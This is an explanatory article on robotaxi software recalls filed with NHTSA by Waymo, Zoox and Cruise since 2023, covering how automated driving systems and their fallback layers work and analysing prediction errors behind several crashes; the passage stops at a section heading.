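# Robotaxi software recalls and the errors that fallback layers did not stop

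## How does a robotaxi drive itself, and what is a software recall?

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers and is driven by an automated driving system (ADS) instead of a person. The ADS is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. Three companies have run robotaxis on American roads and later recalled their software: Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet; Zoox, owned by Amazon; and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise no longer runs robotaxis because General Motors stopped funding that business in December 2024.

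Since 2023 the three companies have filed at least sixteen recalls of driving software with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In many of them the company reported no hardware fault, unlike in the more familiar recalls of parts such as airbags or brake hoses. The software instead made errors such as wrongly predicting where another vehicle would go or giving one driving rule priority over another. Robotaxis also have fallback layers, which are systems and procedures meant to keep the car safe when its normal driving fails, but these did not prevent the errors.

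### From sensors to steering

A robotaxi might be driving at 25 mph on a street with one lane in each direction when it comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. The van's hazard lights are on, its driver is unloading at the rear doors, and a car is coming the other way.

The robotaxi's cameras record shapes, colors and lights. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure distance, and its radar measures how fast things are moving. The car also carries a detailed map of lanes, speed limits and crossings, which it compares with its sensor data to work out exactly where it is. Waymo listed the map as a recalled component alongside the software when it filed a recall in 2024, after one of its cars hit a utility pole (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*).

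Perception is the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects, surfaces and signals around the car. Here the list would include a stationary van, a person behind it and an approaching car, each with a position, a size and a speed. The labels matter as much as the positions, because a robotaxi should drive around a parked van but wait behind one stopped at a red light, and the two look much alike from the back. When Zoox recalled cars that had crossed lane lines unnecessarily, it gave "mislabeled double parked vehicles" as one root cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

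The prediction software then estimates what other road users will do in the next few seconds. It typically produces several possible futures for each road user, with a probability for each. Here, it estimates that the van will probably stay where it is, the person unloading might step into the street, and the oncoming car will most likely keep coming.

Planning then chooses the robotaxi's path and speed. The robotaxi can wait behind the van or cross the center line to go around it. Suppose going around takes six seconds and the oncoming car, traveling at 11 meters per second, is still 100 meters short of the van. The car will reach the van in about nine seconds, and a cautious planner would wait because the margin is only three seconds. But if prediction assigns a high probability to the car turning into a driveway first, the same planner may go. Even perfect sensors would not change that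 choice until the car visibly failed to turn.

Finally, the controls convert the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. This cycle repeats many times a second, so later cycles often correct a wrong estimate before it does harm, but sometimes there is too little time. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that above 40 mph its car could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would continue into its lane. The car could then plan its path around a movement that never happened and be unable to avoid a collision.

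Planning can also go wrong on its own, because driving rules conflict. The car has to cross a center line to get around the van, but it blocks the street if it stays put, so the planner has to rank the two. Waymo partly blamed such a ranking for a 2026 recall. The company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had entered freeway construction zones after "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

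### Which parts are learned

A learned module is a part of the software whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Developers across the industry train neural networks to recognize objects and forecast movement, because nobody can write down in advance everything a cyclist might look like or do. Planning is more of a mixture, in which a trained network may propose or rank paths while hand-written rules limit what the car can choose. A single network can also handle several of these stages.

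It is hard to tell from the recall documents how a recalled car combined trained networks with hand-written code, because the form has no field for it. "Inaccurately confident" fits a trained network that attaches probabilities to its forecasts, but hand-written code can do that too. Waymo came closest to an answer in its school bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It traced the cars' behavior to an August 2025 software release with "changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". Those changes could have been a retrained network, a new type of network or rewritten code.

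An engineer can read a hand-written rule and correct it, but correcting a learned module usually requires more training and a fresh round of tests, because the new training may change behavior in situations unrelated to the original problem. Side effects are not limited to learned modules. According to Waymo, its cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses, but the feature caused trouble around stopped school buses only after the prediction software feeding it changed.

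### What the law counts as a defect

American recall law goes back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which defines "defect" broadly to include any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. A manufacturer has to act when a defect relates to motor vehicle safety, which the Act defines as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens.

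The word "performance" brings driving software under the law, since a car can perform badly with every part intact. Engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for unsafe behavior that occurs because a system's design or training does not cover the situation, even though nothing is broken. Arguments over the word "unreasonable" are about how often the behavior occurs, how much harm it could cause, and whether human drivers do any better.

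Once a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA in a Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it. NHTSA can also open an investigation and ask for a recall, as it did with Cruise, whose cars had been braking unexpectedly. Smart Cities Dive reported that NHTSA asked for the recall on July 17, 2024, Cruise filed on August 9, and the agency then closed its investigation.

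### What a Part 573 report contains

On the form, the company lists the equipment and its production dates, the number of units "potentially involved", and the estimated percentage with the defect. It then describes the defect, the safety risk and the cause, gives a chronology of how it found out, and describes the remedy, which is the legal term for the repair. The last fields cover reimbursing owners and the schedule for notifying them.

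This process suits physical parts, such as brake hoses, better than software. In its school bus report, Waymo entered "N/A" for the part number and named its "5th Generation ADS" as the model. The "production dates" run from the release that introduced the behavior to the release that removed it. Waymo listed the defect as present in 100% of the 3,067 units, meaning that every car ran the same software and could have driven past a school bus under the same conditions, not that every car did.

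The field for the cause ought to be the most useful, but it often contains the least information. Waymo left it blank in the school bus and construction zone reports. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on a recall over collisions with gates and chains, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported". In the driveway report, Zoox largely repeated its description of the defect. Any explanation tends to appear in the defect description or the chronology, usually as a sentence or two in the company's own words. Outsiders get no logs or code to check it against.

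NHTSA answers each report with a letter, which may ask the company for more information. In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter about Waymo cars that mispredicted the movement of a towed vehicle, NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the recalled component properly and explain how it had decided which cars were affected. The agency also reminded Waymo that manufacturers may not sell equipment with a known safety defect until they have repaired it, and that Waymo must submit eight quarterly progress reports. NHTSA's 2026 letters require three annual reports as well.

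Companies amend their reports, so a public copy can be dated later than the recall itself. Waymo first reported the construction zone problem on June 12, 2026, when the remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The public Part 573 report is dated July 2 and describes a finished repair.

### Why the repair often comes before the recall

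In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who must take their cars to a dealer, and some never do. A robotaxi company owns its whole fleet, so it has no outside owners to notify. It sends out new software and checks which cars have it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24E-067* (2024), Cruise's first progress report on its braking recall, shows that all 1,194 recalled cars had been repaired. The ban on selling unrepaired equipment also has little effect here. Zoox, for example, notes in its filings that it has never offered its equipment for sale.

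A company can therefore finish a repair well before it reports the recall. According to NHTSA, Waymo finished the update for the utility pole problem on June 6, 2024 and reported the recall on June 10. The gap was a month for the towed vehicle recall and more than four months for the recall over gates and chains. It was also more than four months for a Zoox recall over unnecessary hard braking. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) dates the last repair to November 7, 2024 and the report to March 13, 2025.

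The school bus recall shows how such gaps arise, because two bodies inside Waymo made separate decisions. On October 30, 2025, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a quick software fix, which reached all cars between November 5 and 17. The Safety Board did not decide on a recall until December 2, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The committee could act as soon as engineers had a better version, but the board had to judge whether the old version had posed the kind of risk that the law covers. The completed repair did not settle that question, because the old software had already been on public roads. In the case of the gates and chains, Waymo discussed comparative risk with NHTSA for months before filing, in its own words, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

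In 2026, companies reported several problems before they had finished fixing them. Waymo reported the construction zone problem four days before it began to update its cars. On July 8, Zoox reported a problem with heavy smoke, and it released new software on July 15. When Waymo filed a recall over flooded roads in May, it wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars had received only an interim remedy. In November, Waymo filed two recalls on the same day. It had completed the update for police hand signals on November 6 but was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

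If a software fix is not ready, a company can tighten the operating limits, which are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it lets the car drive itself. Waymo, for example, took its cars off the freeways. This ended their exposure to freeway hazards at once, but it did not make the software better at recognizing a closed lane.

### Filing a recall without conceding a defect

A company can file a recall without admitting a defect. Zoox told NHTSA that its preliminary view was that neither issue in its hard braking recall was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was low. According to the chronology NHTSA published, Zoox still filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and for the sake of transparency. When NHTSA closed the case, it wrote that its investigators had concluded that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions.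 All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, and three caused injury.

The amount of evidence behind a filing also varies widely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reported the smoke problem after a single event without injuries, the only such event it had found. The gates and chains recall followed sixteen collisions, seven that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo disclosed. The number of recalls a company has filed is therefore a poor measure of how safely its cars drive, because it partly reflects how readily the company files.

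### The recalls since 2023

The "E" in a recall number stands for equipment, because the companies recall the driving system rather than the car. The dates below are from the first report if NHTSA's letter records one, and otherwise from the public copy. The list may be incomplete for the second half of 2026.

| Recall | Date | Company | Vehicles | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23E-029 | April 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus |
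| 23E-086 | Nov 7, 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Could pull over after a crash when it should stay still |
| 24E-013 | Feb 13, 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Mispredicted the movement of a towed vehicle |
| 24E-049 | June 10, 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Could fail to avoid a pole |
| 24E-067 | Aug 9, 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Braked unexpectedly |
| 25E-019 | March 13, 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Braked hard unexpectedly |
| 25E-029 | May 1, 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Mispredicted cars edging out of driveways |
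| 25E-034 | May 12, 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains |
| 25E-037 | May 22, 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Could move off beside a fallen person |
| 25E-084 | Dec 10, 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Moved off before a school bus had stopped signaling |
| 25E-090 | Dec 22, 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Crossed lane lines near intersections |
| 26E-026 | May 1, 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Could slow but not stop for a flooded lane |
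| 26E-035 | June 12, 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |
| 26E-044 | July 8, 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Could fail to detect heavy smoke |
| 26E-086 | Nov 19, 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes |
| Number unconfirmed | Nov 19, 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

Adding up the vehicles would count the same cars several times. Each figure is roughly the size of the fleet that ran the affected software on that date, so Waymo's column mostly reflects its growth, from 444 cars to more than ten times as many in under three years. Rivers (2026) noted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each of the two November recalls appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet. Zoox's figure dropped from 332 to 105 because the earlier recalls included test vehicles with a driver on board, while the smoke recall covers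 only the driverless ones.

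## What are a robotaxi's fallback layers built to catch?

Human drivers pull over when the brakes feel wrong or a snowstorm starts. A robotaxi may have nobody aboard who can do that, so the company has to build the response into the car and its support operation. Waymo and Zoox use duplicate parts, software that looks for faults, planned ways of stopping, a second check on the car's path, remote staff, and limits on where and when the car drives.

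### What engineers mean by fallback

Much of the industry's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Robotaxis are at Level 4, meaning the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within its operating limits and never relies on a person in the car to take over.

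In J3016, fallback is the response to a system failure that affects the ability to drive, or to the car's departure from its operating limits. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, gives the same two triggers. At Level 3 a person in the car has to respond, usually by taking over the driving. At Level 4 the ADS has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself.

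The 2021 edition defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) described it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quoted an earlier wording that did not mention stopping. The British standards body BSI calls the action that brings the car to this condition a minimal risk maneuver.

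In an example from an older edition of J3016 (SAE International, 2016), a driverless car in a city center has a system failure. It turns on its hazard lights, drives to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

These definitions leave out many of the errors behind the recalls. A robotaxi that misjudges an oncoming car on a dry street in its service area has had no system failure in this sense and is still within its operating limits. J3016 counts avoiding the crash as part of the ADS's ordinary work. Waymo and Zoox also have fallback layers for that situation, although J3016's narrower definition of fallback doesn't cover it.

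### Duplicate hardware

Waymo (2020) listed the backup hardware in its robotaxis, which were then Chrysler minivans. Two independent power sources fed each critical driving system. The steering had two controllers on separate power supplies, and either could steer the car alone. A second braking system took over if the first failed. Commands to critical systems could travel over two separate data networks, so the car could still pull over after one network or connector failed.

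In 2020, Waymo's cars ran a secondary computer in the background to bring the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares Waymo's current design to two independent engines. Both computers normally run full workloads in parallel, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. The backup therefore has much more computing power than it would need just to stop the car.

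Zoox calls its design "fail-operational", meaning that the car keeps working after a part fails. A traditional fail-safe system might shut down, but a car at 45 mph still needs its brakes and steering for several seconds after a failure. According to EVMagz, the Zoox robotaxi has two batteries. If a battery or power converter stops working, the car can still pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open the doors.

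Duplicate parts help only if they do not fail together. Separate power supplies, for example, prevent one blown circuit from disabling both steering controllers. When supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Software can easily cause one, because two computers that run the same program on the same sensor data will normally make the same mistake.

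### How a car finds its own faults

A backup also needs something to switch it on. Waymo wrote that its system ran thousands of checks for faults every second. Such checks are common in the car industry, and most are simple.

One group of checks looks for missing messages. A component sends a message at fixed intervals, and a timer raises an alarm if the next one does not arrive on time. A counter inside each message catches a frozen component that keeps sending the same data. Other checks look for implausible values, such as a position that jumps 40 meters in a tenth of a second. A car with two of the same component can also compare their outputs. Waymo's minivans had two motion-tracking units that checked each other, and either could take over from the other.

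A blocked sensor, such as a lidar partly covered in mud, may produce weak or missing data from one direction. Cleaning equipment deals with some of these cases. Zoox (2026) wrote in its *Safety Case Framework* that it treats its sensor-cleaning system like a conventional windshield wiper. People may also interfere with sensors. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo wrote that a car that detects tampering with its outside sensors will stop, or stay stopped, until it is safe to proceed.

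Engineers measure such checks by their "diagnostic coverage", roughly the share of a part's failures that the checks catch. If a part fails dangerously once in a million hours and the checks catch 99% of those failures, an undetected failure will occur about once in 100 million hours. Zoox includes diagnostic coverage in its hardware analysis and uses fault injection, in which engineers introduce a fault to see how the system responds.

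This method works well when engineers can list the ways a part breaks and what its signals look like in each case, as they can for a power converter or a brake sensor. Such a list is much harder to make for a neural network that recognizes pedestrians, because the network's wrong answers have the same format as its right ones.

### Coming to a stop

Once the car detects a problem, it may need to carry out a minimal-risk maneuver. Waymo listed three kinds of trigger: a problem with the self-driving system, a collision, and a change in conditions that affects safe driving, such as a sudden snowstorm. The car could pull over or simply stop, depending on the type of road, the traffic and how much had failed.

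Waymo chooses where to pull over using live information, such as whether there is open curb, along with its detailed maps, parking laws and the effect on traffic. The company uses the same approach for ordinary pickups and drop-offs, so a good pullover depends on much of the software used for normal driving. A badly damaged car may have to stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind.

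The maneuver is based on the assumption that stopping in place or pulling over is safer than driving on. That is usually true, but Cruise's November 2023 recall concerned cars that could pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still.

Regulators can learn from how often robotaxis try to reach a minimal risk condition. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its purpose-built robotaxis on public roads for a year. The exemption required Zoox to report each month on every such attempt and every system failure, with the time, location, speed and software version.

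### A computer failure at 45 mph

An outright hardware failure shows most clearly how the layers work together. Suppose a robotaxi's main computer stops working while the car is traveling at 45 mph, or about 20 meters per second. The design below resembles the one Waymo described in 2020, but the timings are illustrative.

The main computer normally sends a new path to the steering and brake controllers every tenth of a second. The second computer monitors those messages and treats three missing ones in a row as a failure. It therefore detects a failure in 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 6 meters. The controllers still have the last path they received, which covers the next few seconds, so the car does not veer off the road in that time.

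The second computer then takes control through the other data network. It has its own power supply and is already running, so it doesn't need time to start up. If the handover takes 0.2 seconds, the car covers another 4 meters.

Now the second computer has to stop the car. It finds a clear shoulder, signals, moves across and brakes at 2 meters per second squared, which is gentle enough for passengers and the traffic behind. Stopping from 20 meters per second at that rate takes 10 seconds and 100 meters. The whole sequence takes about 10.5 seconds and 110 meters. Braking three times as hard would cut the braking distance to about 33 meters but increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

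A car with Waymo's newer design might be able to keep driving longer, since the remaining computer can run a full workload. But it would have no second computer left, so there would still be good reason to end the trip soon.

Staff get involved once the car is under control. They can speak to the passengers, send another car and dispatch a roadside team. As Fox News pointed out, a remote employee does not become the driver when a Waymo computer fails, so the backup has to be in the car.

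The missing messages triggered this sequence. If the main computer had sent its messages on time but they had contained a dangerous path, the second computer would have needed a way to check whether the path was safe.

### A second check on the path

Both companies have systems that do this. In 2020, Waymo described independent collision-avoidance systems that scanned the road immediately ahead of and behind the car. They slowed or stopped the car if the main system failed to detect or respond to an object in the car's path, even when no part had broken.

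Zoox calls its fallback layer a collision checker. It uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the main system's planned path is safe, and intervenes if necessary. The Next Web (2026) described this ability to veto a planned path as one of the unusual features of Zoox's design.

Waymo now also has what it calls an onboard validation layer. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this is a separate AI-based system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained the need for it to Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

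It is less clear how independent the validation layer is. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo called the layer "separate and rigorous" but also wrote that its foundation model, the large AI model behind its driving software, generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The onboard software mirrors the structure of that model. If the validation layer uses those signals in the car, it depends partly on the model it is supposed to check.

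A check that partly depends on the main system could still reject a path that runs through a solid object or requires a tighter turn than the tires allow. It would be less likely to catch a wrong prediction about another driver if it shared that prediction. Zoox's separate perception system should help when the main system overlooks something, although both can miss the same object if their developers trained them on similar data.

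Designers also have to decide how readily the second system should step in. If it brakes at the first hint of a conflict, it will stop the car for vehicles that were never going to hit it, and another driver may run into the car from behind. If it brakes only when a crash is nearly certain, the car may not have enough room to stop.

### Remote assistance

A robotaxi can also get help from people. In Waymo's system, the car usually starts the exchange by sending remote staff a question about a confusing scene. The staff look at the camera feeds and reply with information or a suggestion, such as a route around an obstruction. Waymo designed the service to respond within seconds. In very limited circumstances, a specialist team can remotely move the car a very short distance at very low speed, such as from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

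Zoox has a similar service called TeleGuidance. Its staff can approve or suggest a route, while the robotaxi remains responsible for the driving. Zoox includes mistakes by these staff and failures of their tools in its overall estimate of risk.

NHTSA's exemption required Zoox to do more than respond to requests. Zoox had to keep a trained assistant on duty and attentive at all times, ready to make any of the cars stop, stay stopped or pull over. NHTSA restricted remote driving to short operations such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle. Zoox also had to report every time a car lost its connection to the operations center for longer than 15 seconds.

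Some alerts do not depend on the driving software recognizing that it needs help. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described a separate system that runs in parallel, detects impacts and notifies the TeleGuidance team. That alert comes after the impact, though, and a person can do little about a crash two seconds away.

Remote assistance therefore suits problems where the car can wait. It also works only if something prompts a person to look. Fox News reported that Waymo's remote agents do not continuously watch every vehicle, so a car that has misread the road without registering any uncertainty may never contact them.

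### Operating limits

Operating limits are meant to keep the car out of conditions its designers have not prepared it for. Waymo's limits in California were broad in January 2026, covering every type of road from parking lots to freeways, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and rain and fog. The main exclusion was driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo could tighten the limits for particular times, places or weather, and could route the rest of the fleet around an unplanned road closure after one car came across it.

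Zoox's limits under the NHTSA exemption were much narrower. Its cars could use roads with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. NHTSA barred them from driving in heavy rain, snow, heavy fog or smoke, on flooded roads, or in winds above 25 mph. It let them deviate from these limits temporarily when needed to respond safely to an emergency.

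Some operating limits are easy to enforce. The company knows each street's speed limit in advance and can route the car around faster streets. Weather forecasts help with storms. But smoke from a burning building can appear on a permitted street at any time, so the car has to recognize it. Zoox's July 2026 recall covered software that might not detect heavy smoke, one of the conditions the exemption excluded. A car with that problem could leave its operating limits without starting the fallback that J3016 calls for.

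### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

In 2020, Waymo divided its safety work into several areas, including "functional safety", which deals with faults and failures, and "behavioral safety", which deals with driving decisions. Two international standards make a similar distinction.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Some malfunctions come from random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint. Others come from systematic faults, which people introduce during design or development. Software bugs are systematic faults, and the standard devotes an entire part to developing and testing software.

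Zoox follows the ISO 26262 process for what it calls the robot platform, which includes the sensors, computers, actuator controllers and their built-in software. Engineers first identify what could go wrong and how serious it would be. They then set safety goals, rate how critical each one is, and turn the goals into detailed requirements. Zoox assesses driving behavior separately, using simulation, closed courses and test drives on public roads.

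ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that functional insufficiencies can cause even when nothing malfunctions. The developers may have left a gap in the specification, for example by never defining how the car should respond to a police officer's hand signals. Or the system may not perform well enough, as when a network trained mostly on upright people fails to recognize someone lying in the road. Much of the work is finding the conditions that expose these weaknesses before a car encounters them in traffic. Zoox's simulations, for example, search for the circumstances in which a collision is most likely.

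In the first example, the robotaxi is waiting behind a delivery van while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Either a malfunction or a functional insufficiency could make the robotaxi pull out and hit that car. If a memory error deletes the car from the list of objects, that is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 applies. If every program runs as its developers intended, the prediction software could still give a 90% probability that the car will turn into a driveway. If the car was always going to drive straight on, that is a functional insufficiency, and ISO 21448 applies.

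The boundary between software faults and insufficiencies is not always clear. Engineers may treat the same behavior as a software fault if a written requirement forbids it, or as an insufficiency if nobody thought to write that requirement.

For the fallback layers, it matters more whether a check can detect the error. The memory error might be detectable, because an approaching car should not vanish from one cycle to the next. The 90% forecast looks normal because it arrives on time and in the right format, its probabilities add up to one, and cars turn into driveways every day. A second computer running the same software would produce the same forecast. A diagnostic can report missing or implausible output but may miss output that is plausible and wrong.

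## How did wrong predictions of other vehicles lead to crashes?

In three of the recalls, the robotaxi had detected the other vehicle but wrongly predicted where it would go. A Cruise car ran into the back of a bus in March 2023. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck in December 2023, and a Zoox robotaxi hit a car that had stopped to let it pass in April 2025. All four collisions caused only minor damage, and none of the companies reported a hardware fault.

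### The bus that hid its own front half

On March 23, 2023, an articulated city bus pulled out of a stop ahead of a driverless Cruise car on Haight Street in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023) and Cruise's filings. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely blocked the car's view of the front section.

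The bus then slowed down. Cruise's software had recognized that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front one. It also predicted that the front section, which it could no longer detect, was still moving forward. Cruise explained in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car reacted to this predicted movement instead of to what the rear section was actually doing. Software that treated the bus as one large box would probably have measured the box slowing and braked.

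The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Cruise called the bus driver's behavior "reasonable and predictable".

A self-driving car should normally keep track of hidden objects, because forgetting a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van would be dangerous. But estimates of a hidden object's position quickly become less accurate. Three seconds after a bus moving at 15 mph disappears from view, it could be 20 meters farther on or nearly at a standstill. On Haight Street, the software gave such an estimate more weight than fresh measurements of the half of the bus directly in front of the car.

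According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the error required three events in order: the car perceived both sections of the bus, the rear section hid the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise's cars encountered buses like this every day, but the company wrote that its driverless cars had covered more than a million miles without another collision of this kind, and that its simulations rarely reproduced the crash even under very similar conditions.

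The million miles are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of them were driven before the software had the fault. Cruise traced the problem to a release of January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The simulations are better evidence, because Cruise could run the faulty version through many variations of the same scene.

Cruise updated the software on its cars within two days, and the recall covered 300 units. The company said only that the new software was a significant improvement near articulated vehicles. It did not specify what it had changed, but a narrow change seems more likely because two days leaves little time to retrain and test a large neural network. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) presents the filing as a voluntary step to be transparent about an "anomalous occurrence".

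### The pickup truck that never straightened out

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the center left-turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on its right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the towed pickup's angle to a "significant steer angle" on its rearmost axle. Since the pickup was facing backwards, this was presumably its steerable front axle, with the wheels turned to one side. Those wheels would have kept pushing the pickup sideways as it rolled. A trailer usually swings wide in a turn and then settles in behind the vehicle pulling it, but this pickup stayed out to the side.

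Waymo wrote in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that this "persistent orientation mismatch" led its car to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The company did not say what the car had predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would fall into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer would, and clear the lane. Or it may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, as vehicles with drivers usually do.

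Researchers have found similar weaknesses in their own prediction models. The 2025 paper *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* presents a model for rare traffic situations and describes two cases in which it failed. In one, a car reversed along a two-way road, but the model predicted that it would drive forward. In the other, a car stood at an angle as if about to back into a parking space. The model predicted that it would reverse, but the car moved forward slightly.

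Prediction models can make worse forecasts when familiar elements appear in unfamiliar combinations. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) sorted recorded traffic scenes by what the self-driving car was doing and what the road users around it were doing. They kept some combinations out of the training data and tested a leading prediction model on them. Its forecasts were 5.0% worse in one test setting and 14.7% worse in another. Changes to the model reduced the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%. The Phoenix pickup fits this pattern because tow trucks, pickups and turn lanes are all common but rarely occur in this arrangement.

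### The second Waymo

The tow truck did not stop after the collision. A few minutes later, another Waymo car came up behind the same pickup and hit it too.

Companies must report such crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, and the website Platform Aeronaut republishes the reports. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7013* (2024) lists the first collision at 10:25, when the Waymo was traveling south at 35 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6878* (2023) lists the second at 10:27, when the other Waymo was traveling east at 23 mph, so the tow truck had apparently turned onto another road in between. Waymo described the gap as "several minutes", although the listed times are only two minutes apart. Both cars were empty and within their operating limits. The collisions were mild because the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds.

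Two cars with the same software don't make independent mistakes. If this pickup's angle reliably produces the wrong forecast, a second car that meets it will almost certainly make the same error as the first. Two human drivers would have brought different habits and experience. If each had a 1 in 50 chance of misjudging the pickup, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would misjudge it would be 1 in 2,500.

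The two Waymo cars approached the pickup on different roads, in different directions and at different speeds, and both predicted its movement incorrectly. This suggests that the error, unlike Cruise's, did not depend on precise timing. Any Waymo that came up beside the pickup was probably at risk for as long as the pickup stayed at that angle, though two collisions are too few to establish how consistently the error would occur.

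Waymo told NHTSA that its cars would meet such a combination of vehicles only in exceptionally rare cases. That may well be true across all the fleet's driving, but in a city with many robotaxis, one rare object can pass several of them in a morning, so the crashes it causes may come in clusters. This is a common-cause failure across a fleet instead of within a single car. Shared dependence on staff can have a similar effect. The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, so many Waymo cars needed help at once that the company could not cope.

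Shared software also lets one repair protect every car. Waymo began sending out new software on December 20, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected cars by January 12, 2024. That was quick for a vehicle recall, but only an immediate warning from the first car, or from staff who had noticed its collision, could have helped the second car in Phoenix.

The affected software had been in use since March 2022, about 21 months before the collisions. Waymo kept its ride service running while it prepared and installed the update, so some cars drove with the old software for up to a month after the company learned of the problem. Waymo justified this on the grounds that the situation arose rarely and had done little damage.

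### The driver who stopped to give way

Zoox's crash happened in Las Vegas on the afternoon of April 8, 2025. An empty robotaxi was heading east in the right lane when a passenger car began what looked like a left turn across the eastbound lanes to go west. If the car had kept going, it would have crossed in front of the robotaxi and left the right side of the road clear. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car.

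The other driver stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi was now steering toward the stopped car. It braked hard, but its front bumper and wheel hit the car's left front, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10473* (2025), a copy of Zoox's crash report.

The same report classifies the robotaxi's movement before the crash as a lane or road departure. Since the other car stayed in the shoulder lane, the collision probably happened outside the robotaxi's original lane. The robotaxi might have missed the car by braking without leaving its lane. If so, the wrong prediction both delayed the braking and led the robotaxi to steer into the shoulder lane, where the other car was.

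Zoox's accounts differ on how the other car behaved. The recall report describes vehicles that creep out of a driveway and then halt. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes a public statement in which Zoox wrote that the car had been "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. Drivers who creep forward are often waiting for a gap, while a quick approach is a better reason to expect the driver to continue. The recall report may be describing a wider class of situations rather than this particular car.

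Zoox initially reported no injuries. It updated its crash report in June 2025 after the other driver claimed to have neck, back and wrist pain.

### What half a second costs

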